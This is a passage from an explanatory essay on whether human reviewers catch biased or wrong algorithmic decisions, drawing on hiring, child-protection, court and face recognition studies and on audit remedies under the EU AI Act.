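A University of Washington experiment found that people deferred much more. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check whether participants were paying attention. All the candidates were men.

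Because participants had to choose three people, they usually ended up with either more white candidates or more candidates from the other group. Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For the high-status jobs, the results were:

| AI recommendations | Chance that the participant chose more white candidates |
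|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
| Severely favoured the other group | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates at almost exactly the same rate as it did. Even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted their choices by about 45 percentage points when the AI severely favoured the other group for high-status jobs. Reviewers who say they don't trust an AI may therefore still be following its recommendations.

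These figures exclude the roughly 15% of rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate. The remaining participants were the more attentive ones, but the bias still affected them.

### Why one experiment found aversion and the other deference

The most likely explanation is that the University of Washington participants had little besides the AI's advice to base their choice on. The four good candidates were about equally qualified, so following the advice didn't seem to mean choosing a worse one. In the Commission's experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, and the professionals had just stated which of these they cared about, so they had their own reasons to disagree with the AI.

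The experiments also measured different things. The University of Washington figures are based on which group got the majority of three places, so a participant who accepted the AI's two recommended candidates and picked anyone else for the third place would count as fully sharing its bias. The Commission measured choices between two people who differed in several ways at once, so the AI's grade was one of many influences.

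Other differences may have mattered too. The Commission's participants were professionals whose pay depended on their choices, and they saw how the AI weighed each characteristic. The Americans received a flat fee and worked under time pressure. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In both experiments, however, biased advice moved people's choices towards the bias.

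Experts doing their normal work often seem hard to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in a different tenth of the ranking from each other, but applicants shown with the better of their two scores were not noticeably more likely to get in.

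Judges also often override risk scores, which protects defendants from bad scores but also means that good ones go unused. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on criminal courts and find little sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores. In the first randomised trial, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but made about as many errors as judges who didn't see them.

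### The worst recommendations get the least correction

Sele and Chugunova tested whether reviewers catch large errors, even if they miss some small ones. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done in a mathematics test. Participants saw a short profile of each pupil and a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to accept the prediction, while 184 could change it.

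People who could change the predictions did so 63% of the time, but they changed the worst quarter less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%). They also changed the worst predictions by less, 9.6 points on average compared with 11.3. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 points, slightly more than the 17.4 points for people who couldn't change the predictions.

The participants couldn't tell which predictions were bad because they had only the pupil profile that the model used. A prediction was far off when a pupil did much better or worse than the profile suggested, and a person with no other information can't be expected to notice that.

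*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers on an American child abuse hotline were less likely to follow their software's recommendation when the risk score on their screens was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had information that the software lacked.

### When people and machines do better together

The strongest evidence in favour of review also comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes an experiment covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to be taken into care.

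The score was based mainly on the family's history with social services and did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Social workers therefore had a good reason to depart from the score, and they did. They investigated about as many families as before and did not focus on those with high scores, but they made better choices about which families to investigate. Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, although a combined measure of harm meets it.

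The score also seems to have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, low-risk Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other low-risk children, but with it the rates were similar. Only 170 of the children were Black, so the true size of the change could be quite different. Gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by at least half, though chance could explain this.

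The experiment shows that a score can help people, but it doesn't directly show that people correct the score's errors. Legal and practical constraints kept the researchers from letting the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. They concluded that social workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have, and protected Hispanic and low-income children from excessive investigation.

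Kaya and Bogers compared all three arrangements at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have seen a list of AI recommendations first, which they can use or ignore. Kaya and Bogers compared the rates at which recruiters contacted women and men across 58,765 vacancies.

Lee and colleagues describe another comparison, from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call screeners used a similar child protection tool. The table shows the results from all three places:

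| | Person alone | Machine alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobindex: rate for women ÷ rate for men | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.854 |
| Allegheny: gap in investigation rates between Black and white children | Not given | 20% | 9% |
| Colorado: extra investigations of low-risk Black children | 60 points | Not tested | Close to zero |

At Jobindex, the figure for the AI alone is calculated as if recruiters had automatically contacted its top recommendations. When recruiters chose from the AI's list, the ratio rose to 0.791. Among the candidates they then added by searching further, it was 0.876, higher than when they ignored the AI altogether. Recruiters may have noticed that the list contained too few women and tried to compensate, but this can't be confirmed from the data.

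Recruiters in the Jobindex study chose when to use the AI, rather than being assigned it at random. They often based this choice on the vacancy's difficulty or industry, and the vacancies where they used the AI may have attracted a different mix of candidates. A ratio closer to 1 also doesn't prove that the recruiters chose better, since the comparison covers everyone in the database, whatever their qualifications. The results do show that people can add something if they can search beyond the AI's suggestions.

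### Wrongful arrests after several people checked

Police forces often say that a face recognition match is only a lead and that officers will check it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor image from the shop's security camera with his old driving licence photograph. An analyst passed on the match, a detective pursued it, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

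Three years later, the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The victim had picked out her photograph after a face recognition match. According to her lawsuit, the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. In 2025, The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after such matches. It found that police could have ruled out most of the suspects with basic checks, such as asking for an alibi or comparing fingerprints.

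These cases involved more than one reviewer, but the reviews were not independent. When face recognition software is wrong, it tends to return somebody who looks like the suspect, and a witness who sees that photograph among five others will naturally pick it. Errors of this kind are the hardest for people to catch. Where false matches are more common for one group, weak review makes wrongful arrests more common for that group too.

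The EU's two-person rule has the same weakness. Two reviewers who look at the same two pictures will probably be fooled by the same lookalikes, so the second will add little. If each missed half of the false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only a quarter would get past both. It would be better to have one person compare the faces and another find out where the suspect was at the time of the crime. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a face recognition match, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one.

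### Taking the blame without having control

A reviewer can also protect the organisation instead of the public. After the fatal Uber crash, prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. But the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for most people's attention to wander. Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one and turned off the car's original emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for an accident as the front of a car absorbs the force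 of a crash.

Oversight serves partly to assign responsibility. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) explain that AI systems cannot be legally liable, so the law puts people who can be liable in charge of them. A doctor who confirms a machine's diagnosis, for example, remains answerable for the treatment. But they also note that reviewers may lack the time or knowledge to challenge a recommendation, and they criticise the AI Act for containing too little about how organisations should arrange oversight.

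Blaming a doctor for ignoring a clear warning in a patient's notes is reasonable, but a recruiter is less to blame for missing an error in one of 400 files, because her employer decided how many she had to check that day. Punishing reviewers can also distort their decisions. A social worker who faces discipline only for missing abuse will want to investigate every family, whatever its score.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

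Agudo and colleagues tested whether people judge better if they decide before seeing an AI's advice. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system. In one of the three cases, the AI's advice contradicted the evidence. In that case, 66% of those who decided before seeing the advice were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. Most of this advantage disappeared after the first group saw the advice and both groups could confirm or change their judgements. At that point, 43% of the first group and 34% of the second were right, a difference that could be due to chance.

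But people who judged first did worse when the AI was right. In the two cases where it was, 35% of them judged both correctly, compared with 63% of those who saw the AI's advice first. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports a more encouraging experiment, on predicting defendants' behaviour before trial. People were most accurate when they made their own prediction, saw the algorithm's and could then revise theirs. An organisation that adopts this method should at least record the first judgement, so that somebody can check whether the advice improved it.

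**Feedback on outcomes.** Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that ordinary people predicted reoffending relatively well when they learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and considerably worse in studies without such feedback. Practice alone may not be enough to teach people to catch errors. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

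Feedback on real decisions is often slow or missing. Recruiters get none on the applicants they reject, and a judge who jails a defendant can't learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Employers could interview a small random sample of the applicants their tool rejects, which would take some time but provide feedback on suitable applicants it wrongly rejected. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

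The professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for guidance on when to override the AI. Social workers in Colorado received training with examples before the trial. They learned to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and that a high score did not justify an investigation if the allegation would not legally count as abuse. In both cases, reviewers depart from the score because of facts it leaves out, which is where they have an advantage. The trial went well, but nobody tested how much the training contributed.

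Overrides are worth auditing because reviewers can discriminate too. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a bail reform in Kentucky, where a risk score set the recommended decision. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

The same could happen with the hypothetical hiring tool that rejects 700 of 1,000 men and 820 of 1,000 women. If recruiters overturn the rejections of 70 men and 41 women, all of those applicants may deserve an interview, but the gap in invitation rates grows from 12 percentage points to about 15. The employer can detect this by comparing how often recruiters overturn rejections in each group. There is good evidence that such comparisons can uncover bias, but little evidence on whether reviewers then change their behaviour.

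An employer can test its reviewers by mixing known errors in with real cases and counting how many they catch. About 80 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate of 70% to within roughly 10 percentage points. The employer also has to measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and someone has to remove them before they affect anybody.

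Planted errors work best for absurd failures, such as a takeaway menu with a score of 94. To test for discrimination, the employer could adapt the paired CV test. Half of its reviewers would see a rejected CV with a man's name, and the other half would see the same CV with a woman's name. The employer would then compare how often each group overrode the rejection.

Testing whether human oversight works addresses the weakness in the law most directly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways to check whether an organisation meets the AI Act's requirements, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer exists and has an override button, but not that the reviewer will prevent biased decisions. The professionals in the Commission's experiment were free to reject the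 AI's advice, yet its bias still affected their choices. Before the Act became law, The Parliament Magazine's article called for compulsory randomised trials of oversight in high-risk uses. Its author argued that if a trial showed that reviewers could not prevent a system's bias, nobody should use that system in its current form.
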